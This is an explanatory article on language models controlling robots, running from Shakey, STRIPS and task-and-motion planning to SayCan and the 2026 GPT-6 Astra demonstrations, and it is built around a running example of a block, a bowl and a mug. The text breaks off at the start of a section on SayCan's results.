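# Language models running robots: from task-and-motion planning and Code as Policies to the agents of 2026, and what has changed

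## What does it mean for a language model to run a robot?

A language model is a program trained on text, and now usually on images as well, that produces text, computer code or commands. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model (one of the strongest general-purpose models of its time) that had no training specific to robots. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, posted a video in which Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The painting brought the subject to a wide public, though researchers were already connecting language models to robots in 2022.

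*OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Simonian gave Astra a robot arm, brushes and a reference image to copy. The arm was an SO-101, which sells for about $150, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). A camera recorded each attempt, and Astra reviewed the result and adjusted the pressure and position of its next strokes. The first bridge was crooked, and the towers and cables came out clearly only on later sheets. Williams shows five attempts, while *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026), a Chinese account of the fifty days after the release, counts four. Astra both planned the strokes and moved the arm. Until then, 徐 writes, a large model attached to a robot had given the orders, and a separate policy (a program that turns observations into actions) had learned from robot data how to move the arm.

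Williams notes that using language models to control robots is "older than ChatGPT". Google's SayCan, in which a language model chose among ready-made robot skills, came out in April 2022, months before the chatbot. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) wrote on 7 September that the ability "has been researched for years". Researchers had long objected that language models answer too slowly for a moving world and have a poor grasp of space and of physical cause and effect, but Isola thought newer models were starting to overcome those limits.

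Opinion has stayed divided since. 徐 cites a poll of more than a hundred researchers at IROS, a large robotics conference, in which about a third thought robotics research was finished and the largest group regarded the big models as one more tool. In November OpenAI disbanded its stand-alone robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, quotes the company as saying that its general-purpose models had turned out to be directly applicable to robots. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, so the move is better evidence of the company's strategy than of its models' abilities.

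### A block, a bowl and a mug

"Put the red block in the bowl" is one of the simplest requests people make of a robot arm, and the evaluation group RoboCurve used it to test Astra on real hardware. The task is more useful for comparing systems if a mug is standing in the bowl.

The instruction does not mention the mug. Some part of the system has to determine that the mug is there, that it is in the way, and where it can go. A language model might do all of this from a camera image, or a programmer might have done most of it months earlier by writing a function called "clear the container". Both robots would look equally capable on video, so it is useful to ask of each system what the model decides and what a person supplied.

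### The layers of a robot system

Engineers usually divide the work into layers. An MIT lecture on manipulation (2025) separates scene understanding and task-level planning, which use discrete symbols, from low-level feedback control, which uses continuous quantities. A finer division has five layers. The speeds given below for each layer are typical of current robot arms but vary considerably with the hardware.

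| Layer | What it computes | In the example | Rough pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Objects and their positions, from camera images | A red block, a bowl, a mug inside the bowl | A few to tens of times a second |
| Task planning | The order of steps | Mug out, then block in | Once per task, or again after each step |
| Motion planning | A collision-free path | A route for the arm that clears the rim of the bowl | Once per movement, in milliseconds to seconds |
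| Inverse kinematics | Joint angles for a wanted hand pose | The angles that put the gripper over the block | Milliseconds |
| Joint control | Motor commands that keep the joints on the path | Holding the arm steady as it lifts the mug | Hundreds to about a thousand times a second |

A motion planner searches for a path between two configurations of the robot, where a configuration is a complete set of joint angles. Motion planning is hard to separate from task planning, because a plan that sets a mug down beyond the arm's reach is useless even if its steps are in a sensible order. Task-and-motion planning (TAMP) therefore searches jointly for a sequence of symbolic actions and for the continuous poses and paths that make the sequence physically possible.

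Inverse kinematics needs a little geometry. The end-effector is the robot's hand or gripper, and its pose is its position together with its orientation. Take a flat arm with two links of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ and joint angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The hand is at

$$x = l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin\theta_1 + l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

Forward kinematics computes the pose from the joint angles by substitution. Inverse kinematics computes the angles from the pose, and *Mobile Manipulation* (Schwertfeger, 2025) calls this the more difficult direction. The two-link arm has two solutions for most reachable points, with the elbow bent one way or the other, and none for a point farther away than $l_1 + l_2$. The calculation uses no knowledge of objects such as mugs.

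Joint control then makes each motor follow the planned motion by measuring the difference between the desired and actual joint angles and driving the motor to reduce it. In lecture slides from the University of Washington, the controller also has a term for accumulated error, which improves precision, and one for planned acceleration, which helps in fast motions.

These speeds explain much of the argument about Astra. In a test by Nvidia that 徐 cites, the model averaged 18.56 seconds per call when it generated actions directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had their simulated arms follow a path at 25 points a second, so an arm would pass through 464 points in the time Astra needs for one answer. A sheet of paper or a mug in a bowl stays still during that time, but a walking robot keeps moving. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the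 Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, needed 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, nearly three hours in total, to produce a 30-second walk, and had to pause the simulated physics during every call.

### Four places for the model

Designers have put language models into this stack at four different places.

In SayCan, the model chose among skills. A skill, or primitive, is a ready-made robot function, such as "pick up this object", that a planner or program can call. If a mug is in the bowl, such a model can choose "pick up the mug", as long as someone has built that skill and the model can find out that the mug is there.

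Code as Policies, also from 2022, had the model write a program that calls perception and movement functions supplied by people. The model can combine these functions with conditions, loops and arithmetic. For example, if something occupies the bowl, the program can move it ten centimetres to the left, then fetch the block. Choosing skills and writing programs are both largely orchestration, which means deciding which perception, planning and motion components run, in what order and with what arguments.

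The model can also describe a good motion and leave the motion itself to a planner. VoxPoser (2023) did this with value maps, three-dimensional grids that score each point in space by how desirable it is for the robot or an object to be there. For the block, the space inside the bowl would score high and the space around the mug low, and a motion planner would look for a path through the high-scoring regions. In a later system, ReKep, the model specified constraints between key points on objects (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, 2026).

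Finally, in direct control, the model itself chooses each place the hand should go, rather than leaving that choice to a ready-made skill or a robot-trained model. Zhang and colleagues still allow inverse kinematics to convert those positions into joint angles, because that conversion is purely geometric. The roboticist Xu Huazhe (许华哲), quoted by 徐, explains the difference using a dish of tomatoes and eggs. Earlier models would plan "open the fridge, take out the tomatoes, take out the eggs" and leave another system to carry out those steps. Astra can tell the hand to move two centimetres to the right and, if the grasp misses, a little further forward.

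That last correction requires a closed loop, in which the system observes the result of each action before deciding the next. A robot that follows a fixed plan without looking operates in open loop. Direct control in open loop would risk hitting a mug in the way. A written program can be open or closed loop, depending on whether it checks the camera as it runs.

The fourth place is easy to confuse with an earlier kind of model, descended from language models, that also outputs motion targets. In 2023 Google took a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, and trained it further on robot data. The result, RT-2, answered an instruction and a camera image with a string of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains most of the string: three numbers for the gripper's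 position, three for its rotation and one for how far it should open. RT-2 was the first vision-language-action model, or VLA, a model that learns from robot demonstrations to map images and an instruction directly to motions. To teach it, Google's staff steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. When Astra controls a robot directly, it produces much the same kind of output without that training, which surprised roboticists.

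A language model's role in running a robot depends on the system it is part of. *Gemini Robotics ER* describes Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a reasoning model that can orchestrate robots through vision-language-action models (VLAs), so one learned model directs another. The Galbot Team ran Astra both alone and with a VLA. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave several language models a range of control methods, from direct motor commands to more abstract ones. A sentence like "Astra controlled the robot" therefore leaves out whether Astra worked alone or with a VLA, and which control method it used.

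### The software in between

All the software between a model and a robot is the harness. It has two parts, and people often run them together.

The robot interface fixes what the model can observe and which commands or tools it can call. Zhou and colleagues gave Astra five tools: one to look, one to consult a demonstration, one to act, one to check whether the task is complete and one to stop. For each arm, the acting tool takes a shift $\Delta p$ in metres, a rotation $\Delta q$, a gripper setting between 0 and 1 and a limit on the number of steps. The software works out the goal from the hand's measured pose at the start,

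$$p_{\text{goal}} = p_{\text{start}} + \Delta p, \qquad q_{\text{goal}} = \Delta q \otimes q_{\text{start}},$$

where $\otimes$ combines two rotations. It moves there in small increments, and if a step would break a joint constraint on one arm it refuses the step for both. It does not guarantee that the path is free of collisions. If the gripper is about to sweep the mug off the table, preventing that is the model's job.

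Zhang and colleagues also use direct control, but with a different interface. Their model outputs a target pose, and the software tries to plan a joint path to it. They deliberately left out "pick" and "place" functions, since these would solve part of the task outside the model. Yet their prompt contains a "task recipe" that describes the task and its scoring stages, along with general advice such as using an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area. They call the main runs zero-shot, meaning the model attempts a task without training on it or seeing examples of it. Papers differ on what other help a zero-shot run can include, and this recipe gives the model much more information than the single sentence about the block.

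The agent shell is the general-purpose program that runs the model in a loop and manages its context, the material the model receives at each call. Codex and Claude Code, which programmers use for ordinary software work, are agent shells. A shell decides, for instance, how many old camera images the model keeps. Zhang and colleagues keep the images from the last two turns and the full text history. If the mug went behind the robot's base ten turns ago, the model no longer has the image and must rely on what it wrote down.

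These terms are used loosely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, refers to "the Codex harness" where "agent shell" would be the exact term. It also says that OpenAI updated Codex alongside the model, so comparing Astra in the new Codex with an older model in the old Codex would change both the model and the agent shell.

The clearest example of how much a shell can matter comes from outside robotics. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares one model's scores under two harnesses on a test built from unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes of its choosing. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with one that preserved its reasoning state between requests and condensed long conversations. The robot interface matters too. In experiments described by The Decoder, success rates fell sharply when low-level steps replaced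 ready-made commands like "grasp object X and lift it".

### What is in dispute

One of the two questions in the dispute over Astra is which parts of these demonstrations are new, given that language models have been choosing skills and writing robot programs since 2022. The painting looks like a bigger departure from SayCan, which chose from a list of skills, than from RT-2, which output strings of numbers.

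When a robot agent does better than its predecessors, the gain may come from the model or the harness, and telling which requires an experiment that holds one of them fixed. ARC Prize kept the model and changed the harness. Zhang and colleagues kept the robot interface and changed the model. The best of their three models had roughly 25 times the success rate of the worst, so the interface alone cannot explain Astra's results there. Most published comparisons are less controlled. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), a system in which Astra commanded the robot's hand directly scored 13 points higher than another team's system that used Astra only as a planner. The two systems also differed in their execution software, training and number of runs, and the paper acknowledges that such gaps "measure systems rather than any single design choice".

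## What could robots plan before language models?

By 1971 a robot could work out a sequence of steps that nobody had written for it. Shakey, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972, was a motorised cart with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. It had no arm, so it moved boxes by pushing them. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints parts of the project's reports, which describe five levels of control. The lowest was the vehicle and its radio link to a computer. The second consisted of simple commands, such as rolling forward or tilting the camera, and the third of ready-made actions, such as "push" and "go to", with built-in error checks. At the fourth level, a planner called STRIPS put these actions in order, and at the fifth, a program called PLANEX carried out the plan.

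The ready-made actions were primitives, like SayCan's skills. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe a STRIPS plan as a sequence of "preprogrammed actions", so the planner chose when to use abilities that people had already given the robot. To suit the camera, the team also painted the boxes and wedges plain red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and lit the room with almost no shadows.

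### States, operators and goals

STRIPS treats a situation as a collection of facts and an action as a change to that collection. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, set out the design before they had finished the program, and the better-known journal article, Fikes and Nilsson's *STRIPS* (1971), followed a year later. For each action a person writes an operator with three parts. The preconditions are facts that must hold beforehand, the delete list contains facts that stop being true, and the add list contains facts that become true. If $s$ is the current set of facts, the robot can apply operator $a$ when $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the new set is

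$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A plan is a list of operators that turns the initial facts into a set that contains the goal. The original program represented its facts as logical formulas and used a theorem prover to check preconditions, but plain sets are enough to show the idea.

STRIPS assumes that any fact an operator does not mention stays as it was. An earlier planner by Cordell Green treated planning entirely as theorem-proving, so it needed extra axioms to establish, for example, that a box stays put when the robot drives across the room. The difficulty of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged is called the frame problem. The STRIPS assumption avoids it and makes the search much shorter, but is correct only if whoever writes the operators includes everything that each action changes.

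Four operators are enough to put a red block in a bowl that has a mug in it, if the bowl can hold only one thing at a time.

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up *x* from the table | *x* on table, hand empty | *x* on table, hand empty | holding *x* |
| Put *x* on the table | holding *x* | holding *x* | *x* on table, hand empty |
| Take *x* out of the bowl | *x* in bowl, hand empty | *x* in bowl, hand empty | holding *x*, bowl empty |
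| Put *x* in the bowl | holding *x*, bowl empty | holding *x*, bowl empty | *x* in bowl, hand empty |

At the start the block is on the table, the mug is in the bowl and the hand is empty. The goal is "block in bowl". STRIPS works largely backwards from the goal: it looks for an operator whose add list would supply the missing fact, then makes that operator's preconditions the next goal. Here only "put the block in the bowl" adds the goal, and it requires the robot to be holding the block and the bowl to be empty. Taking the mug out would empty the bowl, and that is possible at once. Picking up the block is also possible at once, but it fills the hand, and the robot would have to put the block down again before it could touch the mug. Starting with the mug has a similar difficulty, since the hand is then full of mug, but "put the mug on the table" solves it without undoing anything. The plan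 is therefore:

1. Take the mug out of the bowl.
2. Put the mug on the table.
3. Pick up the block from the table.
4. Put the block in the bowl.

The plan includes the mug because a person made "bowl empty" a precondition of the last step. Without that precondition, STRIPS would return a two-step plan that drops the block on top of the mug, and that plan would be correct under the model.

Small descriptions like this one can produce very large searches. In one example, a robot, a pizza, a book and four locations are described with 19 variable values but have 600 possible states, and the number of states grows exponentially as variables are added. Most of the later progress came from better search over the same kind of description. In a retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson write that planning research concentrated for many years on this simple formulation, often using the methods of STRIPS. In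 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues gave the field a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that one planner could read problems written by many different people.

### When the world departs from the plan

Shakey checked its plans during execution, which would be called a closed loop in today's agents. After each action, PLANEX compared the facts in the robot's model with the conditions that the rest of the plan depended on. It then resumed at the latest step from which the plan could still succeed, which could mean repeating or skipping a step. If no part of the plan still applied, PLANEX returned the problem to STRIPS for a new plan.

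One of the experiments that Nilsson reprints tested this recovery, and the team later carried it out and filmed it. Shakey had to push a box in front of a door two rooms away. Its model of the building contained 170 logical statements, a large number for the time. While it was on its way, the researchers put an extra box in front of a doorway it was about to use. Shakey's vision routine would locate the box and add it to the model, along with the fact that the doorway was blocked. STRIPS had stored its plan with the room and door names left open, so PLANEX could fill in different names and send the robot through another room. This required no rule for that particular obstruction, but it did rely on a hand-written vision routine that looked for obstacles and a hand-written predicate, "blocked".

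In 1970, Nilsson and Fikes already planned for STRIPS to produce procedures with loops and conditional branches, not just fixed sequences. They wanted it "to be able to generate computer programs".

### Plans that geometry rules out

The four operators above contain no sizes, distances or joint angles, so the four-step plan can be logically valid but physically impossible. If the mug fits the bowl snugly, the fingers may have no room to close around it. The arm may have no set of joint angles that brings the hand to the mug, or a shelf may block every path. Choices that are fine separately can also conflict. A robot might lift the mug by its rim from above, but if the only free space is under a low shelf, the hand will not fit there, and the robot would have needed a different grasp two steps earlier.

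Separating the two kinds of planning works only if every valid symbolic plan has some physical motion that carries it out. Planning researchers call this condition the downward refinement property. In their survey of the field, *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2021) write that it rarely holds in practice, and they criticise Shakey for having no way to look for another high-level plan when the low-level motions turned out to be impossible. Shakey did find a detour around the box, but only during execution, after it had met the obstacle and recorded it as a symbolic fact. STRIPS did not check during planning whether the motions existed. A cart among large boxes can usually find out safely by trying, but an arm reaching into a bowl may break the mug.

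Task-and-motion planning includes geometry in the search. In the survey's example, a robot must pour the contents of a blue cup into a bowl, but a green block stands where the hand would need to go, so the planner adds a step to move the block first. A collision checker, which tests whether two shapes overlap, detects that the block is in the way, so no person has to specify it as an obstacle.

### Actions with continuous parameters

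In the survey's formulation, an action has discrete parameters, such as which object to pick up, and continuous ones. The continuous parameters are configurations $q$, object poses $p$, grasps $g$ (the pose of the object relative to the hand) and paths $\tau$. In addition to preconditions and effects, each action has constraints that its continuous parameters must satisfy together. For "pick", the object must rest stably at $p$, the grasp $g$ must hold the object, and the configuration $q$ must put the hand where that grasp requires.

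A plan skeleton is a sequence of actions whose continuous values are still open. For moving the mug it is

$$[\,\text{move}(q_0,\tau_1,q_1),\ \text{pick}(q_1,p_0,g),\ \text{carry}(q_1,\tau_2,q_2),\ \text{place}(q_2,p_1,g)\,].$$

The starting configuration $q_0$ and the mug's starting pose $p_0$ are known. The planner has to find the other six values, two of which are entire paths. Moving the block afterwards adds four actions and six more unknowns.

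The constraints tie these values together. If $\mathrm{FK}(q)$ is the pose of the hand that forward kinematics gives for configuration $q$, then picking and placing the mug require

$$\mathrm{FK}(q_1)\,g = p_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{FK}(q_2)\,g = p_1.$$

The low-shelf problem appears here as the same $g$ in both equations, since a grasp must suit both where the mug is and where it is going. Each equation also fixes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. That leaves a seven-joint arm with only one degree of freedom, so randomly chosen joint angles would almost never satisfy the equation. Planners therefore calculate suitable angles with inverse kinematics.

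If no values satisfy all the constraints, the planner needs a different skeleton. In the survey's example, a pot belongs on a stove burner where a kettle is already standing, and the pot has no safe placement until the plan includes moving the kettle. Methods differ mainly in the order in which they search for skeletons and values. Some find a skeleton first and then look for values, others generate many poses and grasps in advance and then look for a sequence that uses them, and some alternate. Finding a plausible sequence often takes little computation compared with checking it for collisions, which favours finding the skeleton first.

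### One planner step by step

*PDDLStream* (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) connects an ordinary PDDL planner to procedures that produce continuous values. Each procedure is called a stream, and a pick-and-place robot needs five of them. A stream can produce one value after another, and whoever writes a stream declares which facts are guaranteed to hold for its values. The planner uses only those declarations and has no access to the geometry inside the stream.

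| Stream | Input | Output | Guaranteed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poses | An object and a region | A placement | The object rests stably inside the region |
| Grasps | An object | A grasp | The grasp holds the object |
| Inverse kinematics | An object, a placement and a grasp | A configuration | The hand reaches the object there |
| Motion | Two configurations | A path | The path connects them and avoids fixed obstacles |
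| Collision test | A path, an object and a placement | None | The robot does not hit the object on that path |

Calling every stream in advance would waste a lot of time on grasps and paths that no plan will use. PDDLStream's better algorithms instead start by assuming that the calls will succeed. If the bowl is empty and the robot only has to put the block in it, one of them, Binding, proceeds like this:

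1. It creates placeholders for values that it has not computed: some grasp, some placement in the bowl, some configurations and some paths.
2. An ordinary PDDL planner treats the placeholders as if they were real and returns a plan: move to the block, pick it up, carry it to the bowl, place it.
3. The algorithm traces which stream calls would have to succeed for that plan to be real. It needs a grasp, a placement, inverse kinematics at both ends and a path for each movement.
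4. It makes the calls in that order and feeds each result into the next. The first real grasp, for instance, becomes an input to inverse kinematics.
5. If every call succeeds, it replaces the placeholders with real values and returns the finished plan.

Suppose inverse kinematics finds no configuration for the first grasp. Binding stops there instead of computing paths to a configuration that does not exist. It also marks those stream calls as used, so the planner cannot immediately propose the same combination again. The planner then looks for a different plan of the same complexity. When it finds none, the algorithm raises its limit on how many stream calls a plan may depend on, and a second grasp becomes available.

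With the mug in the bowl, the first plan still goes straight to the block, but every sampled placement in the bowl fails the collision test because the block would hit the mug. The "move" action requires a path that is clear of each object *at that object's current pose*. The planner can meet this condition by finding a better path or by moving the object, which it can do with its ordinary pick and place actions. So it proposes a plan that moves the mug first. Garrett and colleagues tested almost this situation in simulation, with a red block in front of a blue one. The first plan could never work, but a plan that moved the red block first worked with many different grasps and placements.

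A single failure does not show whether the plan is impossible or the sample was unlucky. In another test, the robot had to pack blocks tightly into a small region. The first plan was always right, but most attempts to fill in its values failed because the blocks collided, so it would have been a mistake to give up on the plan. A further version, Adaptive, keeps earlier plans in a queue and divides its time about equally between trying new values for them and looking for new plans. It did best on the packing problems. A simpler method that computed values in advance solved only 83% of the red-block problems within two minutes.

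The team also ran PDDLStream on a PR2, a two-armed mobile robot. In one task the robot had to cook a green block standing in for a cabbage. Its left arm could not reach the block, so the planner had the right arm set it down where the left could take it, a step that was not specified in the goal. The robot looked at the scene once with its camera, planned, and then executed the plan in open loop. These runs were video demonstrations, so they are good evidence that the planner can find such plans but weak evidence of how often the robot would succeed.

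### Committing early, or solving everything together

PDDLStream plans the whole task down to the last path before the robot moves. By contrast, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's planner in *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now* (2011) makes broad choices first and commits to them, then works out the details of the part at hand. Search grows exponentially with the length of a plan, so several short plans take far less computation than one long one. In a follow-up, *Integrated robot task and motion planning in the now*, the pair solved problems in a simulated kitchen that took about 100 pick or place operations. But an early commitment can turn out badly. A robot that sets the mug down before planning what to do with the block may put the mug where the arm has to pass. It can move the mug again, but some actions, such as pouring, are hard to reverse.

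Optimisation-based methods, such as Marc Toussaint's logic-geometric programming of 2015, take a skeleton and solve for all its values together. They represent each path as a series of configurations and minimise a cost such as

$$\min_{q,\,p,\,g,\,\tau}\ \sum_i \mathrm{length}(\tau_i) \quad \text{subject to all the constraints of the skeleton.}$$

The low shelf at the end of the task then influences the choice of grasp at the beginning, whereas a sampler that produces grasps one by one has to find a suitable one by chance. But these methods improve a candidate solution in small steps and can get stuck at one that still violates a constraint. They work best with constraints whose slope the computer can calculate, which is difficult for collisions between irregular shapes, while a sampler needs only a yes-or-no collision check. Planners can combine the two approaches, and Garrett and colleagues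 listed better combinations as an open problem in their survey.

### What people supply, and what the guarantees cover

A planner can find the step with the mug only because people, or perception software that people have set up, have provided the following:

- **Object models.** The collision checker needs the shapes of the mug, the bowl, the table and the arm. If the model leaves off the mug's handle, the planner may approve a path that goes through it.
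- **Predicates.** Someone has to choose the vocabulary of facts, such as "holding" or "in the bowl". A planner without a predicate for "full of coffee" cannot treat a full mug differently from an empty one.
- **Action descriptions.** Preconditions, effects and constraints have to match what the robot's actions really do. A robot with no description of "push" will not push a mug that it cannot grasp.
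- **Samplers or solvers.** If the grasp stream offers only grasps from above, the planner will not find a solution that needs a grasp from the side.
- **A state estimate.** Something has to determine that the mug is there and where, usually from a camera.
- **A goal.** "Put the red block in the bowl" has to become a formula in the planner's vocabulary. Researchers have since had language models write such formulas, and even entire planning problems.

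In return, the planner offers guarantees that no language model gives. Any plan it returns satisfies every precondition and constraint in the planning model. PDDLStream is also *semi-complete*, meaning that it will eventually find a solution if one exists. This holds because any solution depends on a finite number of stream results, and the algorithm keeps calling the streams until it has produced enough of them.

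When no solution exists, the algorithm may run forever. No algorithm can avoid this in general, because a stream can be any computer program. One could write a stream that simulates another program and certifies the goal when that program halts. Deciding whether a plan exists would then require deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Narrower definitions make the problem decidable in principle, but finding a collision-free path for an arm with many joints is provably hard alone, and practical planners stop at a time limit. A timeout therefore does not prove that no plan exists.

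These guarantees apply only to the planner's model of the world, which may be wrong. "If a solution exists" means a solution within the supplied actions, shapes and samplers. The survey covers only problems where actions have predictable outcomes, the state of the world is completely known, and objects are rigid with known shapes. A cloth in the bowl violates the last assumption, and a mug that slips in the gripper violates the first. If the mug's position estimated from the camera is off by two centimetres, the plan is still formally correct, but the gripper misses the mug. Some planners of the period handled uncertainty by planning over what the robot could and could not be sure of and adding actions to gather information. Others learned samplers or the conditions for a successful action from experience. Both approaches reduced the manual work, though as of the 2021 survey most research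 still assumed perfect observation and control.

### Instructions in English

People could give robots typed instructions from the start. In the experiment with the blocked doorway, the researchers entered "Use BOX 2 to block door DPDPCLK from room RCLK". A program named ENGROB turned the sentence into the logical goal BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2), and STRIPS then planned how to achieve it. The user had to refer to the door by its name in the robot's model.

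SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, accepted much freer English. It controlled a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and pyramids on a table with a box. A user could ask for a block taller than the one the arm was holding and then refer to it as "it", and the program used the grammar, the scene and the earlier conversation to work out which block was meant. If another block was on top of the one the user wanted, SHRDLU moved it off first and could later explain why. It translated a sentence into a small procedure that searched or changed the scene, so the idea of turning an instruction into a program is also about half a century older than Code as Policies. But Winograd had defined the grammar, the word meanings and the blocks by hand, and the program had perfect information about its simulated scene. Applying the method to a real kitchen would have meant writing definitions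 for everything in it and for the many ways people talk about it.

By 2011 researchers were learning part of this connection from data. In *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, Stefanie Tellex, Thomas Kollar and colleagues at MIT worked with a robotic forklift and commands such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck". They showed people videos of a simulated forklift and asked them to write the commands they would have given. The team then marked what each phrase referred to. From these examples their system learned to score how well a phrase fits a candidate object, place, path or action.

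Given a new command, the system splits it into phrases and builds a graph that follows the grammar of the sentence. If $\lambda_i$ is the wording of phrase $i$ and $\Gamma_i$ the things in the world assigned to it and to the phrases it depends on, the system looks for the assignment $\Gamma$ that maximises

$$\prod_i p(\text{phrase } i \text{ fits} \mid \lambda_i, \Gamma_i).$$

For "put the red block in the bowl", the system would compare the objects on its map as candidates for "the red block" and "the bowl", compare places as candidates for "in the bowl", and choose an action for "put" that brings them together. Because it scores each part separately, it can interpret new combinations of familiar phrases. It still needs a map with the objects already located and labelled, a fixed set of possible actions, and examples that cover the kind of language people will use. The command doesn't mention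 the mug, so the graph has no variable for it. Moving the mug would still depend on a planner, or on a programmer who had anticipated this.

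## What did the first language-model planners of 2022 add?

The MIT forklift could follow a command only because people had collected and labelled examples of similar commands. Large language models offered another source of knowledge because they learn from ordinary text, which contains many descriptions of how people cook, tidy up and fetch things. *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision* (Jansen, 2020) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to turn household requests into action sequences for a simulated robot. The model produced the complete correct sequence in 26% of cases without seeing an image. By 2022 larger models could write plausible plans without being trained for the task.

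### Sensible steps that would not run

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 the name of a household task, such as "make breakfast", and one worked example of a different task. "Zero-shot" here meant without further training, so the prompt could include an example. Ten people judged whether the resulting steps would complete each of 88 tasks. They said yes for GPT-3's plans 78% of the time, compared with 70% for plans written by people, who were at a disadvantage because they could use only a limited set of actions.

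But only 8% of GPT-3's plans would run in VirtualHome, the simulated home used for the test. VirtualHome accepts "walk to bedroom" but not "I first walk to the bedroom", and has no action that corresponds to "microwave the chocolate milk". It also enforces preconditions, so a plan fails if it calls for taking milk from a closed fridge.

To repair the plans, the team listed all 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allows. A second, smaller language model turned each step into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings have similar lists. For each step of a plan, GPT-3 proposes several phrases $\hat a$, and the program chooses the allowed step $a$ with the highest score

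$$\max_{\hat a}\,\big[\cos\big(f(\hat a), f(a)\big) + \beta\,P(\hat a)\big].$$

Here $f$ gives the embedding, the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, $P(\hat a)$ is the average log-probability of the words in GPT-3's phrase, and $\beta$ is a weight. The program then replaces GPT-3's wording in the prompt with the allowed step, so GPT-3 continues the plan from a step the simulator can execute. The program also picks the known task most similar to the new one as the worked example.

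| Source of the plan | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3, matched to allowed steps | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters), free text | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex, matched to allowed steps | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% |

Matching each generated step to the closest one on a list of allowed steps made far more plans executable, but raters judged fewer plans correct. Some steps, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", had no single equivalent on the list, and some plans ended early because no allowed step was close enough. Executability is also a poor measure by itself, since small GPT-2 models scored fairly well on it partly by copying the example plan, which ran but did the wrong task.

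When asked to put the red block in the bowl, GPT-3 could write "pick up the block" and "put the block in the bowl", and both steps could be on the allowed list. But it received no information about the room, so it had no way to detect the mug.

### How SayCan chooses a skill

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected a language model to a real robot and to some information about its surroundings. In their system, SayCan, each of the robot's skills has a short label, such as "pick up the sponge", and the program uses the model to calculate how probable each label is as the next line of the plan. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so it can score any phrase by combining the probabilities of its words. Because the model scores these labels instead of writing steps freely, the chosen step is always a skill that the robot has.

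A second number estimates the probability that the skill will succeed from the robot's current situation. It comes from a value function trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The reward is 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails, so an estimate of the expected reward is also an estimate of the probability of success. SayCan uses these values as affordances, the robotics term for what an object or situation makes possible.

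If $i$ is the instruction, $s$ the current state and $\ell$ the label of a skill, SayCan chooses the skill with the highest product

$$p(\text{useful next step}\mid i,\ell)\times p(\text{success}\mid s,\ell).$$

The product estimates how likely the skill is to make progress on the instruction, on the assumption that a failed skill makes none. The full loop is:

1. The language model receives 17 example dialogues, the instruction and the steps chosen so far.
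2. It scores the label of every available skill.
3. The value functions estimate each skill's chance of success in the current state.
4. The program multiplies the two numbers for each skill, and the robot executes the skill with the highest product.
5. The program adds that skill's label to the prompt and starts again, until "done" has the highest product.

Suppose the instruction is "put the red block in the bowl", the gripper is empty and the mug is in the bowl. The numbers below are invented.

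| Skill | Useful next step? | Can it succeed now? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the block in the bowl | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Pick up the red block | 0.40 | 0.90 | **0.360** |
| Pick up the mug | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.032 |
| Go to the sink | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model alone would choose to put down a block that the robot is not holding. The value function corrects this, so the robot picks up the block. At the next step, "put the block in the bowl" will very likely score highest, and the block will land on the mug. The robot could have picked up the mug first, but nothing in the calculation identified that action as useful.

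Google's robot relied less on learned values than this table suggests. Only picking used one, and the team rescaled it by hand so that 0.2 or below counted as impossible and 0.5 or above as certain. For navigation, they used the distance to the target. They always set the value of placing to 1.0 because they found that the language model reliably put "pick up" before "put down". With that setting, the first row of the table would have the highest score, 0.50.

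### Results in two kitchens

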